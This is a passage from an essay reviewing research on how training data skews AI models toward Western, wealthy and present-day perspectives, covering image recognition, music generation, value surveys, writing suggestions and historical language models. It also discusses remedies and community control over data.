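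| Test | English captions only | Captions from all languages, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet (common objects, mostly Western photographs) | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO (finding the caption for a photograph) | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. It also recognised household objects less often in poor homes, with an accuracy of 29.9% for households with monthly incomes below $200 and 62.4% for the richest group. The global captions reduced this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points, so most of it had some other cause.

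Models trained with the English-only filter score higher on the two standard benchmarks, ImageNet and COCO, so a developer who checked only those would conclude that pictures from the rest of the world made the model worse.

This is good evidence about the effect of a filter, since the models differed only in their data. But the pictures were photographs, and recognising a tower doesn't require knowing what it means to people in Tehran. Even a collection with pictures from many countries may show the places as visitors see them. Pouget and colleagues examined a test set with 100 pictures for each of 36 languages and concluded that tourists probably took most of the non-Western ones. Of the pictures from the Arab world, 12% showed cars.

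### Twelve notes to the octave

Music datasets are also lopsided. In *Missing Melodies*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024) surveyed 152 papers that introduced datasets totaling more than a million hours of music. They report that genres from the Global South, which here includes South Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, account for 14.6% of the data. By their count of hours, pop makes up about 21%, rock 17% and folk music only 2%.

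The regional figure is less reliable than the million-hour total makes it seem. The survey lists only about 6,100 hours of European music and 2,800 of East Asian music, so the regional shares seem to come from the small part of the data with usable regional labels. The survey covers research datasets, and commercial music generators may train on quite different data.

The output of commercial generators shows a similar skew. In *Bias beyond Borders*, Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) generated 73,000 tracks in styles from 79 countries and compared them with real recordings. Quality and similarity to real music differed greatly between regions with a lot of recorded data and regions with little. For some regional genres, the generated music was closer to mainstream styles than to the genre in the prompt.

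Adding more files can't fix this if the format can't represent the music. MIDI, the usual format for storing notes as data, assigns pitches to the twelve steps of the Western scale. *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023) explains that a model limited to these steps can't express the quarter tones of Persian classical music, the 53 divisions of Turkish makam, or the sliding pitches of South Indian Carnatic music. Even a million Persian pieces stored this way would teach a model the wrong notes. About half of the music generation papers that Mehta and colleagues surveyed use symbolic formats, of which MIDI is the best known.

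### Which people the models resemble

The World Values Survey asks people about subjects such as religion, trust, family and politics. Atari and colleagues put questions from the survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and the countries furthest from the model included Ethiopia and Pakistan.

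For 49 of the countries, the researchers also had a measure of cultural distance from the United States. The model resembled a country less as that distance grew (a correlation of −0.70), and distance accounted for about half of the variation between countries. Resemblance was even more strongly correlated with a country's wealth and with its score on the UN's Human Development Index (0.85 for both). The bias may therefore be toward rich countries as much as toward American culture.

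The model also grouped things more as people in Western countries do. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", they more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair shampoo with hair, because one is used on the other. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) later found a similar tilt using the same survey. When models answer as a "typical person", their answers place them among the Catholic countries of Europe on a well-known map of national values. Their answers also vary much less than people's. A model could therefore match a country's average opinion and still misrepresent most of the people who live there.

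Atari and colleagues think the training data is the most likely cause, but they didn't train any models to test this. Post-training could have the same effect, since the people who rate answers also come from particular places. Not every developer would want a perfect match, because a faithful copy of a population's opinions would include its prejudices. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, compares five models with Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, and also checks whether the models' answers conflict with human rights principles.

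### Indian writers and American suggestions

A model that reflects a narrow range of people can affect how its users write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short texts in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half of the participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

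The average similarity in meaning between the Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 out of 1 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, as they would if everyone accepted the same stock phrases. To find out which group had moved toward the other, the researchers compared Indians who used AI with Americans who didn't, and Americans who used AI with Indians who didn't. They concluded that the Indians had moved toward American writing, partly because they began to describe their own food and festivals from an outsider's point of view.

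Indian writers also benefited less from each suggestion. They accepted 25% of the suggestions in a typical task, compared with 19% for Americans, but each accepted suggestion sped them up less, and they changed the wording in more of their texts.

The shift in similarity is modest, and the evidence for it is weaker than it appears because the significance test treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them. The study also used a single model, so it can't show that more Indian writing in the training data would have produced better suggestions. Still, it shows that the narrowness matters outside the laboratory. Models playing the party game *Dixit* mostly left out cultural references, while the model in this study supplied references from the wrong culture.

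### Writing from another century

People in the past are also poorly represented in web text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tests three ways to make a model write like books published between 1905 and 1914: prompting GPT-4o with passages from the period, fine-tuning the smaller GPT-4o-mini on such passages, and using GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

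A program that estimates publication dates placed most of GPT-4o's prose in the twenty-first century, even after the model had received 20 examples. It dated the other two models' writing about right. Human experts were shown four answers to a question and asked to pick the one from a real book. They chose the real answer 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and an answer from one of the two unmodified models 14% of the time. The questions were about subjects that people now understand differently, such as the disease beriberi, which doctors of the time often blamed on a fungus.

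The researchers tentatively concluded that a model may have to train on period writing from the start. But GPT-1914 wasn't part of the expert test, and its prose was less coherent than GPT-4o's.

Much larger historical models appeared in 2026. Levine and colleagues built Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. They also trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, the web collection described earlier, which allows an unusually clean comparison between old print and the modern web.

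*Chronologic* tested both models on 866 questions based on 187 old texts. Under one scoring method, a model gets a question right if it assigns a higher probability to an authentic answer from the period than to several wrong or anachronistic ones.

| Type of question | Talkie (print before 1931) | Twin (modern web) |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing for a given setting | 24.9% | 13.6% |
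| Knowledge and reasoning | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Training on old print clearly made the model's probabilities more faithful to the period, but the advantage disappeared when models wrote their own answers. On a scale where authentic answers average 90, a version of Talkie trained to follow instructions scored 32.9 for writing in a given setting, while GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7.

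The models that wrote nineteenth-century prose best had therefore been trained on much more than nineteenth-century prose. They still tended toward caricature, with too many "thees" and "thous" and overly pious women. Underwood and colleagues now think that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can reflect on their own mistakes rather than from models with no knowledge of the present, a considerable change from the 2025 conclusion. But a model that can write one plausible answer may not reproduce how common various ideas were at the time, and researchers can't easily test for this in closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

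Historical models aren't completely free of modern influence either. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany from later text that the filters missed. Its post-training used Claude as a judge, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after that stage. To avoid this problem, Luo and colleagues built their model's sample answers almost entirely from words in the old source documents.

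These models also offer a partial test of Vallor's claim that AI reflects the past. Talkie is worse at predicting descriptions of events after 1930 than descriptions of earlier ones, especially for events from the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar decline in historical models, while a modern Llama model performed about equally well across the centuries. So the historical models' knowledge does reflect the past. Neither test covers values, or shows whether training on more novels from before the cut-off would have helped a model predict how values changed.

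### Adding what is missing

The obvious remedy is to train on more local work. *CultureMERT* (2025) continues the training of a music model on 200 hours each of Turkish makam, Hindustani and Carnatic music, plus 50 hours of Greek traditional music. *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation* (2025) trains small adapters on about 209 hours of Hindustani music and 157 hours of makam. Both projects use recordings, which preserve the pitches that MIDI loses. The GlobalMood study provides evidence that local material improves fidelity, since a model learned much more from listeners' emotion words in their own languages than from English translations.

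National libraries can supply far more text, as Norway's did for the Mímir project. But that study did not test whether the models' opinions had moved closer to those of Norwegians.

Training on many languages at once helps image models, sometimes with only a small drop in scores on Western tests. Pouget and colleagues trained one model on a mixture with five parts global data to one part English. It recognised 49.7% of landmarks and scored 68.9% on ImageNet, slightly better on both than the model trained on global data alone. Another model, which switched to global data for the last third of its training, recognised 49.2% of landmarks. That result doesn't really support their argument that global data should come early because a model that starts on English never fully catches up.

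Training language models on more languages may not be enough to remove Western bias. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained and questioned in Arabic still showed this bias. Arabic text can be a translation from English or an article about Hollywood.

A model can also look up local sources when it needs them. Hershcovich and colleagues favor retrieval because readers can trace the sources and because it can supply works missing from training. They also worry that a citation may only make a weak claim look documented. The earlier experiment with cultural notes on paintings gives some reason for this concern, since even randomly chosen notes helped.

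### Representation and refusal

Klein and colleagues claim that generative AI "can never be representative". Strictly speaking, this is true, because no archive contains the thoughts of people who left no record. What would count as a representative collection is also unclear. Mehta and colleagues consider two standards for music, and no dataset can meet both. Under the first, a model should be equally good at every style, so a tradition with a thousand listeners needs as much data as pop. Under the second, each style's share of the data should be proportional to the number of people who make it or listen to it, which would leave small traditions with almost nothing.

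There is still reason to broaden the training data. The change in captions raised landmark recognition by nearly six points, even though it didn't make the data representative. Klein and colleagues' claim is a better argument against saying that a model represents "humans" than against adding Polish novels to its data.

Communities may also choose not to be included. Lucy and colleagues acknowledge that some people would prefer a filter to remove their pages. If a gap in the data results from such a choice, a developer who fills it by scraping overrules the people who made it.

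*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) examines projects that give artists and communities more control. It distinguishes control over where work is stored, how it circulates, and what happens when a model learns from it. TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative of artists, lets each studio keep its own archive and votes quarterly on how to run the shared one. Some Indigenous groups attach labels to their data that state the community's permissions and restrict later use.

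Artists lose most of their control over their work once training begins. Fifteen British choirs agreed to record a dataset for *The Call*, an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. They consented to training, but they don't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition. A TRANSFER member can withdraw a work from the archive, but nobody can simply remove it from a model that was trained on it. Perry and colleagues want the same rights of attribution, adaptation and withdrawal to apply to models.

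Their proposals would probably make some collections smaller and less balanced, at least at first. They might also add work that can't be scraped, since a choir has more reason to record for a model if it keeps a say in how people use the model.

### Whether creative work is narrower than the web

No experiment has tested whether replacing web text with creative work makes a model better or worse at matching different populations. The makeup of the collections suggests that the answer depends on which populations are compared. The standard creative collections cover no wider a range of languages and regions than the web does. BookCorpus consists largely of self-published popular fiction in English, and the music datasets contain very little folk music. Old books probably represent a narrower range of social classes than the web, because publishing a book required education and connections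 that posting on a blog or forum does not.

Novels portray people who never published anything. A novelist may give a servant or a child whole chapters of thoughts, more than most archives preserve. But those thoughts are the novelist's guesses, and a model trained on many of them would learn how educated writers imagined servants. Court testimony, letters and recorded interviews are better sources for what servants said, but they are scarce.

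Historical print, including creative work, most clearly corrects the web's bias toward the present. Talkie's web-trained twin often chose an anachronistic answer over a real one, and training on old print made such mistakes less common. That print also included patents, case law and newspapers, so the result doesn't show that the novels and poems caused the improvement. It also applies only to places where people kept and scanned the books.
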